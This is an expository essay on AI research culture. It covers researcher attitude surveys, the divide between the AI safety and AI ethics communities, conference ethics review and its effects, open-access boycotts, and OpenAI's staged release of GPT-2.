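| Statement (shortened) | Agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
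| 2. Some AIs, now or later, may have welfare that matters | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| 3. Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| 4. Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| 5. Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| 6. We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| 7. Self-preservation and control drives will emerge | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
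| 8. Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| 9. Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field found that people who saw future AIs as tools also tended to think that the risks are overstated and that an off switch would work (statements 4, 5 and 6). Field calls this the "controllable tool" view. People with the "uncontrollable agent" view expected AIs to develop drives of their own and thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophe (statements 7 and 9). The first group wanted AGI sooner and knew less of the safety vocabulary.

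These are tendencies across the whole sample rather than two separate camps. At least 20% of participants must have agreed both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that people overstate those risks, since 77% and 43% add up to 120%. The two views are compatible, because someone can think a danger deserves attention and still find the warnings exaggerated.

### Does unfamiliarity explain low concern?

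Field suggests that some scepticism about AI safety comes more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. Consistent with this, 15% of people who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well agreed that we can always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

But the same numbers would appear if worrying about AI made people more likely to read about it, or if a third factor produced both. A safety fellowship, for instance, could teach people the vocabulary and surround them with friends who worry about AI. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from one such programme, the ERA fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded the survey.

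Very few safety researchers took part. The shares Field gives for each career match 8 safety researchers out of 86 people, and the group's average ratings match the answers of only seven. Their average rating for the claim that we can always turn AIs off was 1.29, so none of the seven can have agreed with it. If all seven knew the term "scalable oversight", about 4 of the other 18 people who knew it agreed with the claim, or 22%. That is still below 41%, but with so few people, chance could explain a good part of the gap. Knowing the term "instrumental convergence" is also only weakly linked to rejecting the claim that risks are overstated. The correlation is −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in those answers.

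Field also found that the most concerned participants knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning. A sceptic could use the same reasoning to claim that people fear AI because they don't understand it. Anyone who rejects that inference has to be equally careful about inferring that people are unconcerned because they know too little about AI safety.

Field did run a small experiment in which participants read one of four randomly assigned passages and then rated the statements again. Three passages, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary magazine article about AI. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance. A few minutes of reading is a weak treatment, so the result doesn't refute the idea that knowledge changes minds. A better test would randomly assign some researchers to a full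 course on AI safety and survey everyone again a year later.

Some of the written answers also suggest disagreements that seem unlikely to be resolved by explaining what instrumental convergence means. One participant thought that neural networks could never produce AGI, and another thought the most pressing risk was corporations using AI unethically.

### How AI safety became a separate community

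AI safety has its own vocabulary partly because much of the field developed outside universities. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues at Princeton studied the community's epistemic culture, meaning its shared habits for deciding what counts as knowledge. They traced how several groups came together around the ideas of existential risk, AI safety and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money.

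Ahmed and colleagues describe four ways in which these ideas spread: online community-building (through web forums and careers advice such as that of 80,000 Hours), forecasts about AI, research papers and prize competitions. Apart from papers, none of these has to pass conference review. A newcomer can post an argument on a forum, get replies from well-known researchers the same day, and win a reputation or a grant without publishing anything a university would count.

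According to a talk announcement from CITP, the Princeton centre where the study was done, members of the community now work throughout the technology industry, universities and policy organisations, so their ideas reach people who have never visited the forums. The study mostly leaves out other communities by design, so it can't show that AI safety is unusual. Economists, for example, also have their own seminars, favourite assumptions and prizes.

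Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that by building their own intellectual world, safety researchers left behind academia's drawbacks but perhaps also some of its strengths. Both effects seem likely. Conference reviewers in 2014 might well have rejected a paper on how to control a machine smarter than its makers, since no such machine existed to run experiments on. But people who learn a field's arguments from its enthusiasts may never meet a competent critic of those arguments.

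### The case each side makes against the other

AI ethics, the study of present social harms such as bias and surveillance, developed separately from AI safety. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), both fields became more formal from the mid-2010s, as organisations began to use AI systems widely. Ethics researchers organised around principles such as fairness and accountability, and two conferences, AIES and FAccT.

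Safety and ethics researchers describe the same failure differently. Suppose a company trains a hiring program on its past decisions, and the program turns down qualified women. A safety researcher might say the company gave the program the wrong objective, copying old decisions instead of finding good employees. An ethics researcher would be more likely to ask why the old decisions were unfair, who benefits from automating them, and whom a rejected applicant can hold responsible.

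Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, summarise each side's main complaint. The ethics side argues that safety research diverts money, talent and attention to speculative disasters while AI systems are harming people now, many of them from groups that were already badly off. On this view, these people must wait for justice until someone has dealt with a danger that may never arrive.

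The strength of this argument depends partly on whether the two kinds of work compete for the same resources. Politicians have limited time, so a hearing about extinction may well replace one about biased policing. It is less clear that the two compete for money, because a donor who gives to prevent human extinction might otherwise have given to pandemic research, not to audits of hiring software. The argument also assumes that disaster is unlikely or remote, which safety researchers dispute. If they are right about the odds, they could likewise complain that ethics work takes resources from safety work.

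Critics of ethics research complain that engineers often can't act on it. An engineer can't tell from a call for "justice" or "inclusivity" what to change in a model's design or training. This criticism is fair when a recommendation is addressed to engineers, but weaker when it is addressed to someone else, such as a legislator who could require companies to explain their decisions or a manager who could decide not to buy the software. Safety researchers can't yet turn many of their own aims into code either. Their more basic reason for having different priorities is that extinction would harm everyone alive and leave nobody to put things right.

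Safety and ethics researchers disagree partly about who gets to use the word "safety". One natural definition of AI safety is any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out that this definition conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations often talk about their field. It would count someone who fixes a biased hiring program as doing AI safety, though many people on both sides would find it odd to say so.

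### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller also tried to measure the divide. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and searched them for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms. After a language model removed irrelevant papers, 6,442 remained. About 45% of these contained only safety terms, 46% only ethics terms, and 9.5% both.

Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between two people in safety or two people in ethics, compared with around half if authors had chosen partners without regard to field. Roytburg and Miller conclude that four-fifths of collaborations are between people who work exclusively on one subject or the other.

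That can't be quite right, because by their own count 51% of these authors had used both vocabularies. The 83.1% matches their separate figures for safety (73.5%) and ethics (68.2%) exactly if there are only two groups, so they seem to have assigned each author who used both to one group. Some of the similarity between co-authors is also automatic, because a joint paper counts towards each co-author's record. If two people have two papers each, one of them joint, half of their records are identical.

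Roytburg and Miller then looked at chains of co-authors. Two people who have never written together but share a co-author are two steps apart. Of the pairs with one safety author and one ethics author, 16.9% were connected within five steps. When Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels among the authors, the figure was 21.5%, so there is a gap, though not an enormous one.

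They also stress that the links depend on a few people, since the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest chains between the sides. But the figure is still 52.9% when the labels are shuffled. In most co-authorship networks, a few very prolific authors hold the network together, which explains nearly all of this result.

The method is also limited because it sorts papers by their words. Ethics researchers who want a system's decisions to be understandable talk about transparency, while safety researchers with a similar aim talk about interpretability, so two papers on nearly the same problem could end up on opposite sides. The sample also leaves out preprints and forum posts, where a lot of safety research appears.

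Roytburg and Miller recommend shared benchmarks and conference tracks in which safety and ethics researchers review papers together. For example, a shared benchmark might test whether a model resists users who try to trick it into breaking its rules and also whether it treats different groups fairly. Mixed review panels would be easy to try, but they could make it harder for a paper to be accepted if each reviewer thought half of it was unimportant.

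*Studying People to Study AI* lists four ways, identified by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, in which safety and ethics researchers deal with each other: open confrontation, ignoring each other, working separately on good terms, and critical attempts to build bridges. Co-authorship records can identify some of the bridge-builders but can't distinguish the other three categories, because two people who attack each other online and two who have never heard of each other both have no joint papers.

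## Ethical rules at conferences and whether they bind

Since 2020, the main machine learning conferences have adopted codes of ethics, checklists for authors and a separate review for papers that raise ethical problems. Most authors do at least some of the paperwork. Some clearly think harder about the effects of their work, though it is hard to tell how many. There is little evidence that authors change their research in response, except when a conference won't accept a paper until they do.

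### From a code to a condition of publication

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the world's largest scientific computing society, published a new version of its code of ethics on 17 July 2018. According to Nature, it had last redrafted the code in 1992. In the new version, the ACM urges researchers to be alert to how their work can influence society, to protect privacy, and to keep reassessing technologies whose effects change over time, such as machine learning.

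Reading such a code may have little effect on people's decisions. In the same year, Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill gave software developers and students invented ethical dilemmas from working life. They showed the ACM code to only some participants and found no detectable difference in the decisions of the two groups. The result suggests that publishing a code is not enough. But the participants had nothing at stake, so a code might still work when a university teaches it for a year or an employer enforces it.

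A group of young ACM members had already proposed something stronger. *It's Time to Do Something* (Hecht and eleven co-authors, 2018) called for using peer review to make computer scientists discuss the harm their work might do as well as the good. Authors who left out negative consequences would risk rejection, according to *The ethics of computer science* (Gibney, 2018). This would be harder to ignore than a code, because most researchers need publications.

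Some networking conferences had tried ethical oversight before. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2015 paper on internet censorship that tested which websites were accessible by using the browsers of thousands of people without their knowledge. After long debates, the SIGCOMM committee published the paper with a statement at the top about the controversy. Researchers in the field had not yet agreed on what was acceptable.

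In 2020 NeurIPS required every submission to include an impact statement on the good and bad effects the work might have on society. It promised not to reject a paper solely because of its statement. But it reserved the right to reject papers on ethical grounds, in a call for papers quoted in the forum post *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement*.

Reviewers could also flag a paper for ethical concerns. Thirteen flagged papers had strong technical reviews, and the organisers sent these to a group of ethics advisers. NeurIPS rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors made changes, such as rewriting the impact statement or removing a problematic dataset.

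Accounts of these rejections differ. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022) says that NeurIPS could not reject a paper on ethical grounds alone until 2021. But the blog Computational Complexity (2021) quotes the 2020 chairs attributing the four rejections to "ethical considerations".

### What authors wrote in 2020

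*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine et al., 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 papers published at NeurIPS 2020. The statements averaged 169 words, or about seven sentences, and the median was 138 words. The shortest read "Not applicable". The longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, an early large language model. Some of its authors had worked mainly on the ethical analysis.

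Authors opted out of writing a real statement in about 10% of papers. The rate was 25% for theory papers and 1% for papers on the social aspects of machine learning. NeurIPS had said that the statement was optional for very theoretical papers, so it was probably optional for the three-quarters of theory papers that included one.

Ashurst and colleagues counted words to compare how much authors said about benefits and harms. Synonyms of "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement on average, and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. Synonyms of "strength" appeared 1.3 times and synonyms of "limitation" 0.6 times. This measure is crude because an author can describe a benefit, such as a method that could help hospitals, without using any of the counted words. The real imbalance may therefore be larger.

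Priyanka Nanayakkara, Jessica Hullman and Nicholas Diakopoulos read a sample of 300 statements more closely. Ashurst and colleagues summarise the results: 24% of the sample discussed bias, 21% robustness and reliability, 19% privacy, 10% the environment and 6% labour. Some authors left out harms, denied that there were any, or discussed only effects on their own technical field. The word "safety" appeared 202 times in the full set of statements, about half as often as "privacy".

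Grace Abuhamad and Claudel Rheault surveyed authors about writing broader impact statements for *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (2020). The vast majority had spent less than two hours on the statement, and just under half had spent less than one. Only 16% had asked anyone outside their team for help. Some of those who supported the requirement said the thinking was the most valuable part.

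An hour isn't long to predict the effects of a new technology, and most authors hadn't been trained to do it. Prunkl and colleagues describe an earlier British experiment in which nanoscience researchers applying for grants had to list the risks of their projects. Most listed fairly minor risks, such as laboratory safety, and left out future effects on society. In interviews, they said they had felt unqualified for the task. The applicants who considered larger effects had brought in specialists from other disciplines.

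### When the statement became optional

In 2021 the NeurIPS chairs replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist, because authors had asked for more guidance and more flexibility. Authors now answered questions about reproducibility and research ethics, and said whether they had discussed possible negative effects on society. NeurIPS encouraged this discussion but would not reject a paper for leaving it out.

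Liu and colleagues searched the 2021 papers for phrases such as "societal impact" and found a discussion in 768 of them, or 32.9%. A year earlier, when a statement was compulsory, about 90% of papers had included at least an attempt at one. Most authors did not keep up the practice after that year.

The drop may exaggerate their loss of interest, because the discussion counted towards the page limit in 2021, although NeurIPS allowed an extra page. A third of papers is also probably a far larger share than before the requirement, since Birhane and colleagues found hardly any mention of harm in highly cited papers from earlier years.

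Liu and colleagues then read 231 of the 2021 discussions. Although NeurIPS had asked specifically about negative effects, 36% mentioned positive ones. In 14%, authors described harm by malicious users, often implying that they themselves could do nothing about it. Authors proposed a way to reduce harm in 11% of the discussions, but said they had put one into practice in only five (2.2%). Others may have made their work safer without mentioning it, but these figures suggest that authors who thought about harm usually did no more than describe it.

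NeurIPS also gave authors written guidelines, which covered topics such as personal information and bias in data (NeurIPS, 2021). A provisional code followed in 2022, and the final Code of Ethics came out before the 2023 reviews began (NeurIPS, 2023).

### One paper's route through ethics review

Suppose a research group submits a paper to NeurIPS 2026 on tracking one person across several security cameras. The group fills in the checklist, and the paper goes to ordinary reviewers, whom the conference chose for their technical knowledge. One of them notices that the people in the videos never agreed to take part, and flags the paper for ethics review.

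Other conferences use similar forms. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reproduces the ICML 2026 form, on which reviewers who flag a paper say what kind of expert should look at it. The options are bias, privacy, legal compliance, research practice, research integrity, harmful applications and "other". These categories suit AI ethics much better than AI safety. A reviewer who thought a paper would make AI systems harder to control would have to choose "harmful applications" or "other".

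ACL Rolling Review handles papers on language. Its *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* require a written reason for flagging a paper for ethics review. The organisers warn that too many flags burden the process and might hold back valuable research.

An ethics reviewer then reads the camera paper. NeurIPS (2026) asked its ethics reviewers to take up to five papers each, mainly between 6 and 20 July. Ethics review is anonymous, like the technical review. Ethics reviewers compare the paper with the Code of Ethics and suggest ways to reduce the harm. In 2021, each flagged paper was supposed to get two ethics reviewers, and many of these reviewers came from outside machine learning.

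Ethics reviewers also have to decide how serious a problem must be to matter. ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* define a substantial ethical issue as an increased risk of harm "outside the current norms" of language research. This standard protects authors from one reviewer's personal views, but it may also let a harmful practice pass if everyone in the field already follows it.

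The camera paper's authors see the ethics review and can reply. The reviewers usually ask only for a fuller discussion of the problem, but they may also recommend a different dataset, further experiments, limits on sharing the data, or better documentation. In 2021 the language conference NAACL accepted seven papers conditionally, and for most of them the authors had to clarify how they had handled research on human subjects, according to NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (2021).

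Ethics reviewers only advise the programme committee, which runs the technical review and decides whether to accept a paper. NeurIPS says that ethics review is not a punishment and that the committee may reject a paper for gross violations of the code only in rare situations. In past cases, NeurIPS invited authors to revise and resubmit their papers.

The committee has the most power when it accepts a paper conditionally. Liu and colleagues point out that this is the only case in which anyone checks, before final acceptance, that the authors have followed the ethics reviewers' recommendations. NeurIPS conditionally accepted eight papers in 2021, and all were eventually published. If the camera paper receives an ordinary acceptance, its authors can change very little in response to the ethics review.

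Outsiders see little of this process. NeurIPS does not publicly label flagged papers, and authors choose whether to publish the ethics reviews of their accepted papers. That protects authors from online attacks but also prevents other researchers from learning what the committee considers acceptable.

### Flags are frequent and rejections rare

*A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) is the fullest account of an ethics review process. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) searched public ICLR reviews and found that flagged submissions rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. The ICLR row below combines their count with Paper Copilot's submission count. The NeurIPS rows cover only the main track.

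| Conference | Submissions | Flagged | Share | Rejected on ethical grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2021 | 9,122 | 265 | 2.9% | 1 |
| NeurIPS 2022 | 10,411 | 362 | 3.5% | No count published |
| NeurIPS 2023 | 12,345 | 395 | 3.2% | No count published |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 1,100 | 5.6% | No count published |

The 2022 figures, including the 362 flagged papers, come from the organisers of the 2023 review. Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022) give a count of 419 in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*. They found no apparent ethical issue in 103 of these. In a separate track for datasets and benchmarks, they confirmed problems in 31 of 81 flagged papers and recommended rejection or conditional acceptance for four.

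NeurIPS rejected just one main-track paper on ethical grounds in 2021, and did so because the authors could not realistically have made the necessary changes in time. NeurIPS and ICML together rejected about 500 papers in 2025 and 2026 over misconduct by reviewers. Conferences find it easier to punish offences against the review process than research that might hurt someone, partly because it is easier to prove that a reviewer broke a promise than that research will cause harm, and partly because authors can often fix an ethical problem instead of losing the paper.

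Whether a paper gets an ethics review depends heavily on luck. In the 2021 experiment, two committees judged the same 882 papers. One flagged 23 papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but they agreed on only three. If they had flagged papers at random, they would have agreed on fewer than one on average, so the flags carry some information. But a paper flagged by one committee had only about a 13% chance of being flagged by the other.

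Ethics reviewers agreed with each other much more than technical reviewers did about which papers to flag. Bengio and colleagues' percentages imply that when two ethics reviewers read a paper, both found an issue in 39% of cases, both found none in 35%, and they disagreed in 26%. This is about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. So the weak point is flagging, which is left to technical reviewers with little guidance. Some flagged papers whose only problem was badly presented results. Others missed papers on surveillance and on generating realistic faces, which the organisers found late by searching for keywords.

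### Withdrawn datasets that stayed in use

The same searches found papers that used datasets their creators had already withdrawn for ethical reasons. One was DukeMTMC, which researchers made from footage taken by eight surveillance cameras on Duke University's campus in 2014. According to *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020), they used the footage without the consent of the people in it and distributed it openly to researchers in the United States, Europe and China. Its creators withdrew the dataset on 2 June 2019, after reporting in the *Financial Times*.

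Kenneth Peng, Arunesh Mathur and Arvind Narayanan studied DukeMTMC and two other withdrawn image collections, MS-Celeb-1M and Tiny Images. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) cites their finding that published papers used the three datasets hundreds of times in the months after they were withdrawn. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) notes that DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M also remained widely available through file-sharing websites and in modified versions.

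A creator who withdraws a dataset can delete only the original copy. Other researchers may have downloaded it, changed the labels and released it under another name. They also have a reason to keep using it, because reviewers expect comparisons with earlier results.

Use of a dataset may fall eventually. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found four projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that used the dataset MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, compared with 21 in an earlier search. But the two searches may have used different methods, and neither would have caught private use.

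A conference can refuse to publish results that rely on a withdrawn dataset, which the dataset's creators can't do. In 2022 NeurIPS gave authors and reviewers a list of deprecated datasets, so reviewers no longer had to remember which ones had been withdrawn. A rule against using such datasets is probably the easiest kind of ethical rule to enforce, because reviewers can check which dataset a paper used without having to predict the paper's effects.

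Withdrawing a dataset also has drawbacks. *Multimodal datasets* criticises LAION-400M, a huge collection of images and captions from the web, but opposes retracting it. Comparable collections had until then stayed inside large organisations, but outsiders could inspect this one. The paper prefers a stricter licence to limit the dataset's use outside research.

### Whether flagged authors change their research

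Nishi and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether ethics review changes research. Among 47,893 ICLR submissions, they found 2,498 with an ethics flag. Of these, 1,857 were withdrawn or rejected. They then searched for later public versions of those papers and confirmed 446 by reading the likely matches. The original reviewers no longer had influence over these versions, so any change that remained was more likely to be the authors' own choice.

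For each paper, the team compared the flagged problem with the matching part of the new version. In 217 cases (49%), the authors had changed nothing related to the problem. In 153 (34%), they had mainly changed the wording, for example by adding a passage on possible harms. In the remaining 76 (17%), they had changed their methods or procedures, such as by removing information that identified people, restricting access to data, seeking consent or adding safety tests.

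The 17% probably underestimates how often authors fix real problems, because many flags are mistaken. At NeurIPS in 2021, both ethics reviewers found no issue 35% of the time. If the same share of the flags in this study were unfounded, and nobody changed anything in response to those, the figure would rise to about 26%. The study also leaves out abandoned projects and papers accepted at the first attempt, whose authors were under more pressure to make changes. But authors may have made some of the 76 changes for reasons unrelated to the flag.

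The team read the full review history of 25 papers to find out why so few authors changed their research. It also invited the papers' authors to interviews, but only three agreed. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. One interviewee called peer review "an editorial process", and another compared it to a coin flip.

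The interviewee's coin comparison was reasonable, because an author whose paper fails can send it to another conference, where a new committee may well miss the problem. Nishi and colleagues therefore want authors to tell the next conference, in confidence, about any earlier flag and how they responded to it. An independent ethics reviewer would then look at the paper again. Authors would have less reason to hope for inattentive reviewers, but conferences would need a way to catch authors who didn't disclose a flag.

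### Paperwork or training

Critics can argue that authors write a short passage to satisfy these rules, reviewers check that it exists, and the research goes ahead unchanged. Computer security researchers, whose conferences have also required ethics sections, report the same problem in *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025) and worry about standard text with little thought behind it. One says that reviewers can't determine whether the research was ethical, only whether the authors addressed ethics in the write-up. A harmful project may therefore do better in review than a harmless one if its ethics section is written more carefully.

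Defenders reply that even a short exercise makes people think. Jack Poulson, founder of the industry watchdog Tech Inquiry, made this argument about the 2020 statements in a news report reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society. New habits take time, and a doctoral student who answers the same questions for every paper may later choose projects differently. No study has followed students for long enough to check. The number of statements fell sharply once they became optional, which is evidence against fast learning, but authors had had only one year of practice and very little guidance.

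The rules also make it acceptable for reviewers to raise ethical objections. A reviewer who complained in 2015 that a face recognition dataset lacked consent might have been told to comment only on the science. Now a reviewer with the same complaint can tick a box and get an expert opinion. But when an ethical concern was raised about an ICLR paper, usually only one of its three to five reviewers raised it, according to Nishi and colleagues, while the rest discussed technical matters.

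Some of the security researchers interviewed for *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026) consider the right to reject papers essential for enforcing standards. One conference chair said that authors also learn from being rejected. The usual counterargument is that a rejected paper will appear elsewhere, though one junior researcher wondered whether less prestigious conferences would copy the leading ones.

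On the evidence so far, the critics are mostly right about the effect on research. The defenders' claim about habits is plausible but largely untested. Conditional acceptance and bans on particular datasets work better than general statements because authors know what they must do, someone can check it, and publication depends on it. They work best on fairly narrow problems, since it is much easier to require authors to remove people's names from a dataset than to choose another research question after they have finished the work.

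Ethics review at conferences happens late, and better forms can't change that. By the time reviewers see a paper, the researchers have usually collected the data, built the system and done most of the experiments. Stanford University has tried to intervene earlier with its Ethics and Society Review. Researchers who apply for certain grants describe the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them. A panel from several disciplines responds, and the university doesn't release the money until the researchers have completed the review. This gives them a strong reason to take the panel seriously while they can still change the plan easily. According to Luccioni and colleagues, the NeurIPS process helped to inspire internal reviews at Stanford, Microsoft and DeepMind.

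Early reviewers know less about what a project will find, so they will miss harms that appear only in the results. They also cannot constrain a researcher who has other funding. Grant review suits university groups well, but a company that funds its own research can choose whether to set up a similar panel and whether to follow its advice.

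## Openness, secrecy and the withholding of research

Ethics review covers only research that somebody wants to publish. Machine learning researchers have traditionally wanted to publish nearly everything, free to read and often with the code and data, in keeping with what Merton called communal ownership. They have probably defended this norm more actively than any other, and have twice organised against journals that charged readers. They agree much less on what to do with results that could help someone cause harm. The companies that train the most capable models keep much of their work on those models secret.

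### Two revolts against paid journals

In 2001 the field's leading journal was *Machine Learning*, which cost institutions $1,050 a year. Its publisher, Kluwer, kept the copyright and didn't let authors post their articles on their own web pages. Leslie Kaelbling, a professor at MIT, had started a free rival in 2000, the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR). Volunteers ran it, and authors kept their copyright.

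In October 2001, forty members of *Machine Learning*'s editorial board, about two-thirds of the total, publicly resigned. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Michael Jordan, a professor at Berkeley, sent out their joint letter, which JMLR hosts as *Leading ML researchers issue statement of support for JMLR* (Jordan, 2001). The signatories pointed out that authors received none of the journal's revenue, and saw little benefit in letting a third party earn money as an intermediary between authors and readers.

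Kluwer (2001) replied eleven days later. It defended the prestige of *Machine Learning* but promised to post accepted articles free on the journal's website and encouraged authors to post their own copies. The *Boston Globe* reported that Kluwer had dropped its ban on posting after the resignations. Robert Holte, the journal's editor, thought the two journals could coexist but noted that JMLR had no track record. JMLR went on to rank first among 74 AI journals in a citation index for 2002.

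The second revolt began in April 2018, before Springer Nature launched *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a subscription journal. Thomas Dietterich, one of the forty who had resigned in 2001, coordinated a pledge not to submit to, review for or edit the journal. The pledge collected 2,160 signatures in under three days, according to Retraction Watch's *Thousands boycott new Nature journal about machine learning* (2018), and about 3,000 by 15 May, according to a *Science* report cited in Price's *Why are AI Researchers Boycotting a New Nature Journal* (2018). The signatories also opposed journals that are free to read but charge authors.

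Springer Nature argued that it was fairer to spread the costs of a selective journal among many readers than to charge a few authors. Times Higher Education's *Machine learning scientists protest as Nature moves into field* (2018) reported that the company had told investors how it used its brand to charge academics premium prices, which is unlikely to have helped its argument.

Dietterich had hoped the boycott would prevent an expensive closed journal from becoming established, but it did not. The journal launched in January 2019 and marked its fifth anniversary with *Anniversary AI reflections*, a feature by Ferruz, Zitnik, Oudeyer and others (2024). It now lets authors pay to make a paper free to read, an option the signatories had also rejected. But the field's main outlets are still conferences whose papers anyone can read for free.

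Most of these people lost very little by acting together. The board members of 2001 gave up unpaid work, many of them already had secure reputations, and a rival journal was already running. The signatories of 2018 could keep publishing at conferences. They also had leverage, because a journal depends on researchers to write and review its papers. Young authors took a bigger risk in 2001, since a tenure committee would recognise *Machine Learning* but perhaps not JMLR.

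Both campaigns were about who could read papers that researchers had chosen to publish, and neither obliged anyone to publish. A commenter on Retraction Watch's article found it odd that researchers who had left universities for Amazon or Google were so angry about subscription fees when their own work could now disappear from public view.

### What OpenAI held back

OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, announced a language model called GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model had learned to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, and it could continue a prompt with several coherent paragraphs, though it often took a few tries to get a good result. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would publish a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withhold the full model, the training code and the dataset.

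In February 2019, OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 but withheld the full version, fearing that people would use it to generate "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale", such as fake news, spam and impersonations. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure it was right. It knew that other groups could reproduce the model, but wanted to give the field time to discuss what to do about such systems.

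According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI adopted what is now known as staged release only in May. The first public version had 124 million parameters. OpenAI released one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. Meanwhile, it let four outside research groups study the larger versions. Cornell University, for example, tested how easily the text deceived people, and the Middlebury Institute looked at how extremists might use it.

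Many researchers disliked OpenAI's original decision to withhold GPT-2. VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI’s controversial model is a potential threat to society* pointed out that outsiders could not fully verify the results, a serious complaint in a field that settles arguments by running the same test. The EFF, a digital rights group, left open whether the decision was right but objected to OpenAI hinting at dangers without backing them up. Others suspected a publicity stunt, an accusation a former OpenAI intern discusses in KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019).

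OpenAI also had defenders. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that researchers had to start considering misuse before releasing models. Even *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), which set out a case for release, declined to say whether OpenAI should have released the model.

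Two master's students at Brown University built their own version of GPT-2 and published it, partly to show that withholding the original was futile. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, also reproduced the model and meant to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. His decision made little difference once the Brown students had published theirs, because a result that several people can reproduce becomes public if any one of them releases it.

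### What the delay taught

Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, reported what OpenAI had learned in the nine months. They monitored online forums where people organise abuse and disinformation, and found people talking about misusing GPT-2, but hardly any explicit plans and no sign that anyone was writing the software to do it. The people who discussed it seemed to know little about machine learning, and the talk had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues thought that press coverage of OpenAI's announcement had prompted the talk, which would mean that the company's warning had drawn attention to the possibility of misuse.

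The lack of visible misuse doesn't show that GPT-2's staged release worked. The model may have been of little use to criminals, since getting convincing text from it reliably still took a lot of human effort. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that governments and sophisticated criminal groups may also have used it without anyone noticing.

The delay gave OpenAI information it didn't have in February. The Cornell researchers asked people how credible they found the text. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million one, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*. The small difference between the two largest models was a good reason to stop worrying about releasing the full one. OpenAI also published a template of its legal agreement with the outside groups, although each agreement had taken a lot of negotiation.

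Later events suggest that OpenAI was worried too early, or about the wrong things. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that people often misused its models in different ways from those it had feared most. According to Willison's *GPT-2 five years later* (2024), anyone could by then train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20. Jack Clark, who had helped to write the 2019 announcement, in 2024 compared predictions like those it made to financial trading, where a person can be right about what will happen but badly wrong about when. In a passage quoted in *GPT2 five years on*, he recommends policies that would be good in any future over confident bets on one risk.

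The mistake did the field fairly little harm, because the delay lasted nine months. Staged release can also fail because a model gets out too soon. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as an online service and planned to release the weights, the trained numbers that make up the model, later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that somebody leaked the weights after 12 days. That left too little time for serious research on the system's social effects, which takes weeks at the very least.

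### When publication helps attackers

OpenAI called its policy "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security for telling a software company about a flaw before telling everyone else. Its critics also borrowed from computer security, arguing that attackers would discover the knowledge anyway, so secrecy would mainly hurt defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warn that arguments that hold for software flaws may not hold for AI.

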